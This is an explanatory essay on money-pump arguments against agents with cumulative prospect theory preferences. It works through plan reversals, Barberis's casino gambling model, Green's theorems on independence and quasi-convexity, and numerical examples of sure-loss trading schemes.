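# Money pumps against agents with prospect-theory preferences

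## What are prospect theory, a reversed plan and a money pump?

Prospect theory is a model of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992. It is probably the best-known rival to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In prospect theory, agents judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point instead of by their total wealth. They also distort probabilities, usually giving unlikely extreme outcomes too much weight and likely ones too little. Because of this distortion, an agent may make a plan, see part of the uncertainty resolve, and then want to reverse the plan, although nothing has happened that the plan had not allowed for. Someone who foresees the reversal may be able to offer the agent a series of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves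 the agent worse off whatever happens. Economists and philosophers call such a series a money pump, and some use money pumps to argue that rational agents must maximise expected utility.

### Expected utility and the cyclic pump

Here, a lottery means a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An even chance of $100 or nothing is a lottery, and so is $50 for sure. An agent that maximises expected utility gives every outcome a number, its utility, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and picks the lottery with the highest total. Utility need not rise in proportion to money, so the agent can be as cautious as it likes about large stakes, but it must use the probabilities unchanged.

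That restriction corresponds to an axiom called independence, which says that a preference between two lotteries does not change when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a simple example of a violation. Someone prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, because the even chance might leave them with nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since either lottery might leave them with nothing and $3 million is the better prize. Both preferences sound sensible, but the second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a one-in-three risk of getting nothing placed in front of each. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that $3 million has less than twice the utility of $1 million, and the second implies that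 it has more than twice.

Professionals make such choices too. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 156 money managers to choose between $25,000 for certain and a bet on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The bet paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. The certain sum was chosen by 68%. Tversky and Kahneman then replaced the $25,000 that both options paid below 30 points with nothing, and 77% preferred the option that could pay $75,000. In all, 53% of the managers switched from the first option to the second, which violates independence.

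The classic money pump exploits a simpler fault than this, circular preferences. In Gustafsson's version, a university dean in 1955 can offer a candidate three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank outweighs a slightly smaller salary, but prefers C to A because the gap in pay is large. The candidate starts with A, then pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

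The candidate has suffered a sure loss, which means ending with less than one could have kept for free, whatever happens. An expected loss is milder because the agent ends with less on average, but not in every case. Someone who buys an ordinary lottery ticket accepts an expected loss, but may have good reasons to buy it, or may win. It is much harder to find a reason for paying $60 to end up where one started, so arguments about rationality rely on sure losses. Gustafsson adds that the agent must know the whole sequence of offers in advance, because losing money to someone better informed need not be a sign of bad preferences.

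The dean's scheme fails against an agent with prospect-theory preferences, at least while the reference point stays fixed. As the formulas below show, such an agent gives every lottery a single number and picks the lottery with the highest, so its preferences cannot form a cycle. To exploit the agent, a seller has to use the way those numbers change over time.

### Cumulative prospect theory

The 1979 version of the theory distorted the probability of each outcome separately. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that this could lead an agent to choose one lottery over another that offered better prizes at the same odds. A simple scheme could take such an agent's money. The 1992 version, called cumulative prospect theory, removes this defect with an idea from the economist John Quiggin. It distorts the probability of getting a given gain or better, or a given loss or worse, instead of the probability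 of each outcome. From here on, "prospect theory" means the 1992 version.

The theory has two components. The value function v turns a gain or loss x, measured from the reference point, into a subjective value:

> v(x) = x^0.88 for gains (x ≥ 0)
>
> v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses (x < 0)

The exponent 0.88 makes each further dollar count for a little less than the one before, in both directions. The factor 2.25 is loss aversion: a loss counts for two and a quarter times as much as an equal gain. The weighting functions w⁺ (for gains) and w⁻ (for losses) then turn probabilities into decision weights. Both have the form

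> w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

with c = 0.61 for gains and c = 0.69 for losses. With c = 1 the weight would equal the probability. All four figures are the median estimates of Tversky and Kahneman. The weights for gains come out as follows.

| Probability p | Decision weight w⁺(p) | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 5.5 |
| 0.031 (1 in 32) | 0.103 | 3.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.261 | 1.3 |
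| 0.25 | 0.291 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.421 | 0.84 |
| 0.80 | 0.607 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When a lottery has several gains, the weight of each is w⁺ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w⁺ of the chance of doing strictly better. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die roll that pays its face value in dollars if even and costs its face value if odd. The $6, $4 and $2 prizes each have a one in six chance, or about 0.167, but their weights at the median parameters are 0.239, 0.097 and 0.085. The best prize is therefore overweighted and the other two are underweighted. These weights describe the agent's preferences, and it still knows that the die is fair.

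For a lottery with only two outcomes, a better one b with probability p and a worse one a otherwise, the calculation is short. Ebert and Strack, in *Until the Bitter End*, set it out by cases:

> Both gains: V = w⁺(p) · v(b) + (1 − w⁺(p)) · v(a)
>
> A gain and a loss: V = w⁺(p) · v(b) + w⁻(1 − p) · v(a)
>
> Both losses: V = (1 − w⁻(1 − p)) · v(b) + w⁻(1 − p) · v(a)

Suppose a lottery offers an even chance of $100 or nothing. The value of $100 is 100^0.88, or 57.5, and the weight of an even chance is 0.421, so the lottery's value is 0.421 × 57.5 = 24.2. A sure gain of about $37 has the same value, so that is the lottery's certainty equivalent. An agent that valued the lottery at its average payout would have a certainty equivalent of $50. Tversky and Kahneman tested 25 graduate students, who made long series of choices between lotteries and sure amounts. The students' median certainty equivalent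 for this lottery was $36.

Now suppose the agent could lose $100 instead of getting nothing. The loss contributes −2.25 × 0.454 × 57.5 = −58.8, which brings the total to about −35, so the agent refuses. It would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible gain were at least roughly $274. The fit is worse here, since the students' median answer was $202. An agent built from the separate medians of several parameters need not behave like the median person.

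Later work gives further reason to treat the 1992 figures only as a convenient standard. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, put the mean of 607 published estimates at 1.955. For the other parameters, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, found that the average pattern agrees with the theory but that the variation between studies is "vast" and depends heavily on how the experimenters measured them. This variation is less of a problem for money pumps, because any weighting function other than w(p) = p violates independence somewhere. The parameters determine which lotteries produce violations and how large those violations are.

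### Why the plan reverses

A game has two stages. In the first, there is a 75% chance that the game ends and pays nothing, and a 25% chance that the player goes on to the second stage. In the second, the player chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000.

Before the game starts, an agent can plan either to take the sure sum, which gives a 25% chance of $3,000, or to gamble, which gives a 20% chance of $4,000 (0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20). With the weights in the table, the first plan scores 0.291 × 1,148 = 334 and the second scores 0.261 × 1,478 = 386, so the agent plans to gamble. In money, the two plans are worth about $737 and $868 to the agent.

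Suppose the agent reaches the choice. The $3,000 is now certain, so its weight is 1 and its score is 1,148. The 80% chance of $4,000 scores 0.607 × 1,478 = 898, which makes it worth about $2,270 to the agent. The agent takes the $3,000, though nothing unexpected has happened and its parameters are the same as before.

Getting through the first stage multiplied both probabilities by four, from 0.25 to 1 and from 0.20 to 0.80. For an expected-utility maximiser, this would multiply both sides of the comparison by four and leave the preference unchanged. Under prospect theory, the weight of the $3,000 rose by a factor of 3.4, from 0.291 to 1, while the weight of the $4,000 rose only by a factor of 2.3, from 0.261 to 0.607. The $3,000 gained more because it became certain, and the weighting function is steep near certainty. Generally, when part of the uncertainty resolves, the probabilities of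 the outcomes still in play rise, but their weights do not rise in proportion. If the two options were close enough to begin with, their ranking flips.

The calculation assumes that an agent who gets through the first stage considers only what can still happen and ignores the 75% risk it has just survived. How an agent handles the reversal depends on whether it foresees it and whether it can commit to a plan. A naive agent picks the plan it now likes best without foreseeing that it will change its mind. In the example, it plans to gamble and then takes the $3,000. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best option available given those choices. It knows that it will take the $3,000, so it values its place in the game at $737 from the start. A committed agent carries out its original plan and gambles, either because some device binds it or because it simply resolves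 to do so, which philosophers call resolute choice. The candidate who lost $60 to the dean was a fourth kind of agent, one that judged each swap in isolation and made no plan. Gustafsson calls this myopic choice.

### The casino gambler

In *A Model of Casino Gambling*, the economist Barberis (2009) worked out the effect of the reversal over a longer sequence of bets. In his model, a casino offers up to five even bets in a row, each to win or lose $10, and the gambler may leave after any of them. The gambler has prospect-theory preferences over his total winnings for the evening, and his reference point stays at the wealth he brought with him. Loss aversion makes any one of these bets unattractive alone, and Barberis asked whether the gambler would ever enter the casino.

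He might, because being free to leave lets him change the odds. Suppose he plans to go home if he loses the first bet, and otherwise to keep playing while he is ahead and leave if he falls back to even. This plan gives him a 1-in-32 chance of winning $50, 3 in 32 of winning $30, 2 in 32 of winning $10, 10 in 32 of breaking even and 16 in 32 of losing $10. His average gain is zero, but the plan makes five symmetrical bets resemble a lottery ticket, since he can lose at most $10 and the $50 prize is unlikely enough for him to overweight it heavily. With an exponent of 0.95, loss aversion of 1.5 and a weighting parameter of 0.5, the plan has positive value and he goes in.

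The probabilities change as he plays. Suppose he has won four times and is $40 ahead. When he made his plan, the $50 prize had a probability of 1 in 32 and a weight of 0.103 (see the table above). It now has a probability of one half and a weight of 0.421, so its probability has risen sixteenfold but its weight only fourfold. Because of this, and because he values the step from $40 to $50 a little less than the step from $30 to $40, he takes his $40 and leaves. Barberis shows that he does so for any exponent and any weighting parameter between 0 and 1.

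When the gambler is losing, he departs from his plan in the opposite direction, and more seriously, by continuing to play when he had planned to stop. A loss of $50 was unlikely at the outset, so he overweighted it and planned never to get near it. After a few losses, it is no longer unlikely and no longer carries extra weight. The value function is also convex below the reference point, so each additional dollar lost hurts less than the last, and he would rather risk losing more for a chance of recovering. Although he planned to lose at most $10, he has a 1-in-32 chance at the outset of losing all five bets.

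Barberis computed this for 8,000 combinations of exponent, weighting and loss aversion. The naive gambler enters the casino under 1,813 of them. Under 1,021 of those, he plans to stop early when losing and continue when winning, then does roughly the opposite. Under the other 792, he already plans to play longer when losing, so he roughly follows his plan. Most of these 792 combinations have much weaker weighting than the 1992 medians, or a much lower exponent and less loss aversion. At the medians themselves, he stays out of a casino that offers only five bets, but Barberis proves that he would enter one that offers 26 or more. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, found people reversing their plans in the same way, both in brokerage records and in experiments.

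The sophisticated gambler, who knows he would chase his losses, enters for only 753 of the 8,000 combinations. The committed gambler enters for the same 1,813 combinations as the naive one, with the same plan, and keeps to it. Barberis suggests that he might stick to the plan when losing by bringing a small amount of cash and leaving his bank card at home.

The naive gambler has not yet been money-pumped. With even bets his average result is zero however long he plays, and the harm is that he ends up with a lottery he would have refused at the start. If he wins only 46% of the time, each $10 bet costs him 80 cents on average, and he usually plays longer than the committed gambler and so loses more. Ebert and Strack prove that with a rich enough choice of bets he never stops. Even so, he may go home ahead on any given evening, so his loss is only an expected one. To make the loss certain,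 a seller has to build trades around the moment when the plan reverses. The economist Jerry Green proved a set of theorems showing that this is possible for some preferences and not for others.

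## How does a reversed plan become a sure loss?

Suppose the agent in the two-stage example already holds the cautious plan, a contract that pays $3,000 if the game reaches its second stage and nothing otherwise. A seller offers another contract, which gives an 80% chance of $4,000 if the game reaches that stage. Before the game starts, the agent prefers the seller's contract, but once the second stage arrives it will want its own back. The seller can set the charges for these swaps so that the agent pays something however the game turns out.

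### The pump, trade by trade

Before the game starts, the seller offers to swap the $4,000 plan for the agent's $3,000 plan plus a fee of $50. The fee lowers every outcome of the new plan, so the agent would have a 20% chance of ending $3,950 up and an 80% chance of ending $50 down. With the 1992 median parameters, the scores are:

> Keep the $3,000 plan: 0.2907 × 1,147.8 = 333.7
>
> Pay $50 for the $4,000 plan: 0.2608 × 1,462.2 − 0.6690 × 2.25 × 31.27 = 381.3 − 47.1 = 334.2

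Here 0.6690 is the weight w⁻ of an 80% chance of a loss, and 31.27 is 50^0.88. The new plan scores slightly higher, so the agent pays. The agent would refuse at $51, so the seller could not have charged much more.

The game now has a 75% chance of ending at the first stage. If it does, the agent has lost $50 and received nothing in return.

If the game goes on, the agent holds an 80% chance of $4,000, which it now values at about $2,270. The seller offers to take this gamble back in exchange for the original $3,000, less a fee of $700. The agent prefers $2,300 in hand to the gamble, so it accepts. It would have accepted any fee below about $730.

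| What happens | Chance | Agent refuses both trades | Agent accepts both trades | Loss from trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game ends at the first stage | 75% | $0 | −$50 | $50 |
| Game reaches the second stage | 25% | $3,000 | $2,250 | $750 |

In both cases the agent ends up poorer than if it had refused to trade, although each trade looked like an improvement when the seller offered it. The seller takes no risk because it acquires the agent's claim to the $3,000 in the first trade, hands it back in the second, and never has to run the 80% gamble. It makes an average profit of $225 per game from a plan that would have paid the agent $750 on average.

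Most of that profit comes from the second fee, but the loss is certain only because of the first fee. If the first swap were free, an agent whose game ended at the first stage would end up with the same amount as if it hadn't traded, and only one agent in four would lose anything.

### How much depends on the agent's accounting

These fees depend on how the agent counts what it pays. The calculation treats the $50 as one of the lottery's possible outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that there is no formal theory of how people frame their options, but they expect people to treat a $20 bill with $10 returned in change just like a $10 bill, which favours counting the fee and the prize together. An agent that valued the fee as a separate sure loss would pay only about $35 for the first swap.

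The second fee is more sensitive to how the trade is framed. The seller does best to hand over $2,300 without mentioning a fee. If the agent saw the trade as receiving $3,000 and then paying a charge, loss aversion would cut the most it would pay from about $730 to about $210. The agent would still lose in every case, but by less.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's reference point moves to its new, slightly lower wealth after the first payment, but the pump works without this assumption. If the reference point stays at the agent's starting wealth, the agent still counts itself $50 down at the second stage, and keeping the gamble would leave it with a 20% chance of finishing below its reference point. That makes the sure sum more attractive, and the most the seller can charge rises to about $760.

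Published estimates of the weighting parameter vary widely, but the example does not need exactly the 1992 value of 0.61. If the exponent of the value function stays at 0.88, the plan reverses for any weighting parameter from 0.61 to about 0.91. Closer to 1, the weights are so near the probabilities that the agent prefers the gamble at both stages, so it pays for the first swap and declines the second.

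An agent that maximises expected utility will never pay for both swaps. It ranks the two plans the same way before the game starts and at the second stage, so it wants at most one of the swaps, and the fees make each trade less attractive.

### Green's two theorems

Economists had often remarked that someone who violates the independence axiom could be led to "make book against himself", or accept a set of bets that is bound to lose. Green (1987) observed in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory* that apparently nobody had written the argument down, and set out to find when it holds.

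Green's agent has a function V that gives a number to every lottery, meaning a probability distribution over final payoffs, and it prefers the lottery with the higher number. Green requires V to be continuous, so that a tiny change in a lottery makes only a tiny change in its number. He also requires V to respect first-order stochastic dominance, which means V must rank one lottery above a second if the first offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum and a better chance of reaching some sums. Prospect theory meets both conditions as long as the reference point stays fixed.

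An outsider, who plays the part of the seller, then works on the agent in two ways. He can present the risk the agent faces as a lottery that resolves in stages, and after each stage he can offer a new lottery in place of whatever remains. Green calls such a scheme a manipulation. A manipulation is acceptable if the agent likes the staged lottery at least as much as what it started with, and if at every later point it likes the replacement at least as much as the lottery it gives up:

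> V(replacement at n) ≥ V(what the agent holds at n), for every point n that the lottery can reach

At each swap, the condition compares only what the agent holds with what the outsider offers. In the worked example, the agent's first swap meets this condition before the game starts, and its second swap meets it at the second stage.

By Theorem 1, if V satisfies independence, no acceptable manipulation can leave the agent with a payoff distribution that its original one dominates. The outsider therefore cannot collect a payment that is never negative and is positive on average. This holds because an expected-utility maximiser's score for a lottery is the average of its scores for the branches, weighted by their probabilities. Replacing a branch with one at least as good therefore never lowers the lottery's score, and after any number of acceptable replacements the agent still scores its position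 at least as highly as its original one. A position that the original dominates would score lower, so the agent cannot have reached one.

Theorem 2 covers everyone else. If V violates independence anywhere, and the outsider can observe how the agent's original risk turns out, then there is some uncertain starting position from which an acceptable manipulation makes the agent poorer. (As printed, both theorems state the dominance the wrong way round, but the proofs leave no doubt about which way Green meant.)

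The proof constructs the pump. If independence fails, there are two lotteries F and G that the agent values equally, a third lottery H, and a probability α for which the agent is not indifferent between the mixtures:

> V(F) = V(G), but V(αF + (1 − α)H) < V(αG + (1 − α)H)

Suppose the agent starts with the mixture that contains F, and the outsider arranges for the uncertainty to resolve in two stages. The agent first learns whether it gets F or H, and then learns what that lottery pays.

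Before the first stage, the outsider offers to replace F with G. The agent strictly prefers the mixture that contains G, so it will accept even if the outsider subtracts a small fee from every possible payoff. If the first stage leads to H, the agent has lost the fee. If it leads to G, the outsider offers F back. The agent values F and G equally but now holds G minus the fee, which is worse than F, so it will accept F minus a small fee. In both cases, the agent ends with its original lottery less some money.

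To fit the two-stage example to this pattern, let G be the 80% chance of $4,000, F a sure $2,270, which the agent values equally, H nothing, and α 25%. At the start, the agent values a 25% chance of $2,270 at about $558 and the $4,000 plan at $868. An agent that began with the $2,270 plan would pay up to about $135 for the first swap, and at the second stage it would take the $2,270 back for free or for a token payment. If it paid the full $135, it would lose at least that much in every case, compared with $50 for the agent that began with the $3,000 plan. The seller would collect less than from that agent if the game reached the second stage, and more if it did not.

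Green notes that a theorem very much like his second appeared in Menahem Yaari's 1985 lecture, *On the Role of "Dutch Books" in the Theory of Choice*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose. The term comes from probability theory, where it is used to argue that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept such bets.

### What the seller needs

Theorem 2 shows that a pump exists for any agent that violates independence, but the seller needs a lot to find and run it, starting with knowledge of the agent's preferences. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* recounts an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa that shows why. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and the agent will draw a ball at 9:00. An orange ball pays a fixed prize, while a white ball gives the agent a choice between $1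 million for sure and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 the agent must announce what it will choose if it draws white, and at 9:05 it makes the choice.

In the economist Maurice Allais's two well-known choices, most people prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery that pays $5 million with a 10% chance, $1 million with an 89% chance and nothing with a 1% chance. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose someone with these preferences plays Raiffa's game. At 8:55 they will announce the sure million if orange pays $1 million, and the gamble if orange pays nothing. By 9:05 the orange prize is out of reach, so someone who looks only at what can still happen will choose the same way in both versions. They must then go back on their announcement in one of them.

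A seller must know the agent's choice at 9:05 to know which of the two games to offer. An agent with the 1992 median parameters never reverses its plan in either game. It values $5 million about 4.1 times as much as $1 million, so it chooses the gamble at both 8:55 and 9:05, whatever orange pays. A seller who used Raiffa's urn on this agent would earn nothing.

A wrong guess can also lose the seller money. If an agent pays $50 for the $4,000 plan and then declines to swap back, the seller holds a claim to $3,000 and owes an 80% chance of $4,000. Overall, the seller has a 20% chance of losing $950, and its average profit falls to zero.

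The seller also has to control how the uncertainty unfolds. If a single draw settled everything, with a 20% chance of $4,000 and an 80% chance of nothing, the agent would never reach a point where it wanted the $3,000 back. Green's seller can always add a stage because Green's agent cares only about the final distribution of payoffs, not whether a lottery resolves in one step or two. An agent that disliked or liked suspense might charge or pay for the added stage, which would change the arithmetic.

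The seller must also see the result of the agent's original lottery. If it cannot, it can still take over the agent's contract and pay the agent according to a separate draw with the same odds. The agent would lose as much on average as before, but the loss would no longer be certain. In about 19% of cases, the seller would have to pay the agent $2,250 when the original contract paid nothing, and the agent would do better than if it had refused to trade. Green concludes that without this information the seller can leave the agent with a worse distribution of payoffs, but not with a worse result in every case.

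For the loss to be certain, the agent must judge each offer alone. When it pays for the $4,000 plan, it values the plan as if it will carry it out, without considering what it will want at the second stage. An agent that expected the second offer would have reason to refuse the first. At the second stage, the agent must also ignore the 75% risk it has already survived. Lotito notes that the economist Mark Machina calls this assumption consequentialism, and that the argument that violating independence leads to inconsistent choices depends on it. Machina rejects the assumption. An agent that follows his proposal still counts the risk it has run, so it keeps the gamble at the second stage.

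Finally, the agent must already hold a suitable lottery. Theorem 2 shows only that some starting position makes the agent exploitable, and Green says that we cannot dismiss such preferences on these grounds without reason to think that people are actually in those positions. The seller cannot solve this by giving the agent the $3,000 plan, because that would cost $750 on average and win back only $225. An agent that starts with a fixed sum of money is harder to exploit. Green's Theorems 3 and 4 show that a seller can do it only if the agent's preferences are not quasi-convex, meaning that the agent sometimes strictly prefers a random mixture of two lotteries to either lottery alone.

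These conditions are demanding, but someone who designs a game or runs the market where its tickets are traded could meet several of them. A casino decides how its bets resolve and sees every result. It does not know each gambler's preferences, but it can watch what gamblers do and adjust its offers.

### Why the pump runs once per chance event

The dean in the previous section could repeat the three swaps for as long as the job candidate had money, but the seller in the two-stage game cannot repeat its swaps. After the second swap, the agent holds a sure sum and won't trade it back for the gamble. It preferred the gamble only while there was a 75% chance that the game would end at the first stage, and that stage is now over. The seller needs a new game to exploit the agent again.

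In the LessWrong post *Money pumping* (2009), Stuart Armstrong distinguishes the two cases. He calls a pump "strong" if it returns both parties to exactly the situation they started in before any lottery comes due. He calls it "weak" if it returns them to the situation they would have reached without trading, though some lotteries may have come due. He shows that an agent with complete and consistent preferences is immune to strong pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive (if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C). It is immune to weak pumps if and only if its preferences also satisfy independence. A weak pump works once for each lottery the agent holds. Armstrong writes that the opportunity "might never happen again; or it may happen regularly."

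His version of the weak pump also shows that the seller needs to own very little. The seller proposes a binding agreement instead of exchanging contracts before the game starts. Under the agreement, the agent will give up the $3,000 for the 80% chance of $4,000 if the game reaches its second stage. The agent pays for this agreement because it prefers the resulting plan. At the second stage, the seller offers to undo the exchange for another fee. If the game ends at the first stage, the seller never has to produce the gamble.

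A seller cannot get more out of one game by breaking its 25% chance into smaller steps if each step can only end the game or bring the second stage closer. At the 1992 medians, the agent prefers the $4,000 plan until its chance of reaching the second stage rises above about 89%. It then switches to the $3,000 and has no reason to switch back as the chance rises to certainty, so the plan reverses only once, however many steps the seller adds.

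The seller could charge more often if the agent's chance of getting to choose could fall as well as rise. Suppose the agent gets to choose only if a particular candidate wins an election. The agent would want the $4,000 plan while the race was open, the $3,000 once the win looked nearly certain, and the $4,000 plan again if late results put the win in doubt. A seller who was there each time could charge for every switch. But each switch would need another piece of news, so the number of charges would still depend on how many chance events occurred, whereas the dean needed no chance events.

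An agent might also be slow to learn to avoid these losses. Green suggests that if people learn their preferences, those that lose money in this way would be discouraged and would presumably disappear in the end. An agent with circular preferences could lose everything in an afternoon, but one that violates independence loses at most a few fees each time it meets the right kind of lottery and the right kind of seller together. If that seldom happens, it may never lose enough to notice.

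## Which feature is exploited: probability weighting, loss aversion or a moving reference point?

The agent in the two-stage example lost money partly because it already held a risky contract. Most people who meet a seller hold only a sure sum of money, so the seller must first persuade them to take on some risk. Whether that leads to a sure loss depends on the agent's preferences over random mixtures of lotteries. If the reference point stays fixed, probability weighting is the only feature of prospect theory that can make a mixture look better than its parts.

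### Starting from a sure sum

Green's Theorem 3 covers agents with quasi-convex preferences, for whom a random mixture of two lotteries is never strictly better than both of them. If such an agent starts with a sure sum, no acceptable manipulation can leave it with a payoff distribution that the sum dominates, so it always keeps some chance of ending with at least as much as it had. Theorem 4 shows that if an agent's preferences are not quasi-convex, there is some sure sum from which an acceptable manipulation leaves it with less in every case.

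To see why Theorem 3 holds, suppose the agent swaps a sure sum for a staged lottery that it likes at least as much. The lottery is a random mixture of its branches, so under quasi-convexity at least one branch must be at least as good as the lottery, and therefore at least as good as the original sum. The seller can replace that branch only with something the agent likes at least as much. The same reasoning applies at every later stage, so one path through the scheme ends in a lottery that the agent likes at least as much as the original sum. Since the agent prefers more money to less, that lottery must have some chance of paying the original sum or more.

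The proof of Theorem 4 is a recipe for a pump:

1. Find two lotteries and a random mixture of them that the agent strictly prefers to both.
2. Offer the mixture to an agent whose sure sum equals the mixture's certainty equivalent.
3. Let chance decide which of the two lotteries the agent gets.
4. Buy that lottery for its own certainty equivalent, which is smaller than the sum the agent gave up.

Unlike the seller in the two-stage game, this seller does not have to find an agent who holds a suitable lottery or observe its outcome, because the agent starts with no risk. Green therefore regards the results as a strong argument that preferences should be quasi-convex, but only a qualified argument for independence.

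Quasi-convexity is a weaker requirement than independence. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, studied agents that satisfy a condition called betweenness: if two lotteries are equally good, every random mixture of them is exactly as good. Such an agent can make the choices Allais described, which violate independence, and still have quasi-convex preferences. A seller can exploit the agent if the agent holds a suitable lottery, but not if it holds a sure sum.

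### The two-ticket example

An agent with the 1992 median parameters is different. Ticket 1 gives a 10% chance of $1,000. Ticket 2 gives a 1% chance of $3,979. The agent values them equally:

> Ticket 1: 0.1863 × 436.5 = 81.3
>
> Ticket 2: 0.0553 × 1,471.6 = 81.3

Each ticket is worth about $148 to the agent. Now suppose a coin toss decides which ticket the agent gets. Before the toss, it has a 0.5% chance of $3,979, a 5% chance of $1,000 and a 94.5% chance of nothing:

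> Even chance of either ticket: 0.0372 × 1,471.6 + (0.1382 − 0.0372) × 436.5 = 98.9

That is worth about $185, although neither ticket is worth more than $148.

Suppose the agent is about to receive a sure $185, which it counts as a gain. The seller offers the coin toss for the tickets instead, and the agent agrees. (The seller can add a few cents to make the agent strictly prefer each trade.) After the toss, the agent learns which ticket it has and accepts the seller's offer of $148 for it, because it values either ticket at $148. The agent ends with $148 instead of $185, a sure loss of about $37. Since the seller buys the ticket back before its draw, the seller never pays out a prize.

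The value function is a power function, so the example works at any scale and the seller can repeat the scheme. An agent with $148 left will give it up for a coin toss between two tickets whose prizes are a fifth smaller than in the first round, and will then sell whichever ticket it gets for about $119. The agent loses a fifth of its remaining money each round, so it has about $95 of its original $185 after three rounds and about $20 after ten. This seller can start another round with a new coin toss, whereas the seller in the two-stage game had to wait for a new game before charging again.

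### Why the mixture looks better than the tickets

The cause is the shape of the weighting function at small probabilities. The value of a lottery over these two prizes is the weight of getting at least $1,000 times the value of $1,000, plus the weight of getting $3,979 times the extra value of the larger prize. The coin toss averages the two tickets' probabilities, but the resulting weights are higher than the average of the tickets' weights.

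| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Average of the two weights | Weight in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least $1,000 | 0.186 (10%) | 0.055 (1%) | 0.121 | 0.138 (5.5%) |
| $3,979 | 0 (0%) | 0.055 (1%) | 0.028 | 0.037 (0.5%) |

A function is concave if its value at the average of two points is at least the average of its values at those points, and convex if its value there is at most that average. If the weighting function for gains were convex everywhere, the mixture's weight for each prize would be at most the average of the tickets' weights. The mixture's score would then be at most the average of the tickets' scores, so the mixture could not be better than both tickets. Convex weighting therefore gives quasi-convex preferences over gains, however many prizes there are.

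The converse is much harder to prove. In *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, Wakker (1994) showed that preferences are quasi-convex only if weighting is convex, and that a mixture is never strictly worse than both lotteries only if weighting is concave. He used rank-dependent utility, a model that weights probabilities as prospect theory does for gains but has no reference point, and his proof assumed a continuous utility function. Yang's thesis, *Risk and Welfare* (2020), removed that assumption in a chapter co-written with Wakker. Wakker and Yang (2021) also apply the result to the 1992 version of prospect theory.

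Wakker's theorem implies that the agents Dekel described cannot have prospect-theory preferences. A weighting function for gains that is both convex and concave is a straight line, so the agent does not distort probabilities.

*The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) describes the typical estimated weighting curve as concave at first and then convex, crossing the line w(p) = p at a probability of about one third. The 1992 curve for gains has this inverse-S shape and becomes convex a little above 40%. A seller who wants to exploit an agent with a sure sum should therefore offer long shots, and their prizes must differ. An even mixture of a 10% and a 2% chance of $1,000 is a 6% chance of $1,000, which is better than one ticket and worse than the other.

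At high probabilities the curve is convex and the agent dislikes mixtures. It values a sure $2,270 and an 80% chance of $4,000 equally, but values a coin toss between them at only about $2,144. A seller can exploit this only if the agent already holds the coin toss. The seller first offers to replace the 80% chance of $4,000 with a sure $2,270, for a fee of $126, which leaves the agent with $2,144 however the coin lands. If the coin would have given it the 80% chance, the seller then offers to give that chance back and refund $44 of the fee, which the agent likes just as much as keeping the $2,144. The agent ends with what it would have had anyway, less $126 or $82. Both the concave and convex parts of the curve can therefore lead to sure losses, but an agent that holds only money is vulnerable only on the concave part.

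For losses, the agent instead prefers mixtures where the weighting function is convex, so a seller would look for likely losses rather than unlikely gains.

These results apply to agents with a given curve. Yang reports that people in experiments dislike mixtures more often than they like them, which suggests that many people would be harder to exploit in this way than an agent with the 1992 medians.

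### Loss aversion alone

A seller cannot exploit loss aversion if the agent uses probabilities unchanged and its reference point stays fixed. The agent then maximises expected utility, with a utility function that has a kink at the reference point. The kink may lead the agent to refuse many favourable bets, but it cannot cause a violation of independence, so by Green's Theorem 1 no acceptable manipulation can leave the agent with a sure loss.

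Without probability weighting, ticket 1 is worth about $73, and ticket 2 would have to pay about $13,700 to be worth the same. An even chance of getting either ticket is then worth exactly the same amount, so the seller has no reason to toss the coin.

When the agent does distort probabilities, loss aversion gives it some protection. So far the agent has given up a sum that it had not yet counted as its own. Suppose instead that it pays for the coin toss out of its existing wealth and counts the price as a possible loss. The most it will pay is the price P that brings the score of the whole deal to zero:

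> 0.0372 × v(3,979 − P) + 0.1010 × v(1,000 − P) − 2.25 × 0.8411 × P^0.88 = 0

Here 0.8411 is w⁻(0.945), the weight the agent gives to a 94.5% chance of losing the price. Solving for the price shows that the agent would pay about $85. If it weighted losses and gains equally, with a loss-aversion coefficient of 1 instead of 2.25, it would pay about $199.

What happens after the payment depends on the reference point. If the reference point stays at the agent's original wealth, the agent considers itself $85 down once it has paid. Ticket 1 then gives it a 10% chance of finishing $915 up and a 90% chance of finishing $85 down, which it dislikes as much as a sure loss of about $6.60, so it will sell the ticket for about $78.50. Ticket 2 leaves a 99% chance of finishing $85 down, which the agent finds as bad as a sure loss of about $16.40, so it will sell that ticket for about $68.70. Either way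 the agent is certain to lose money, though less than the $21 or $33 it would lose without loss aversion.

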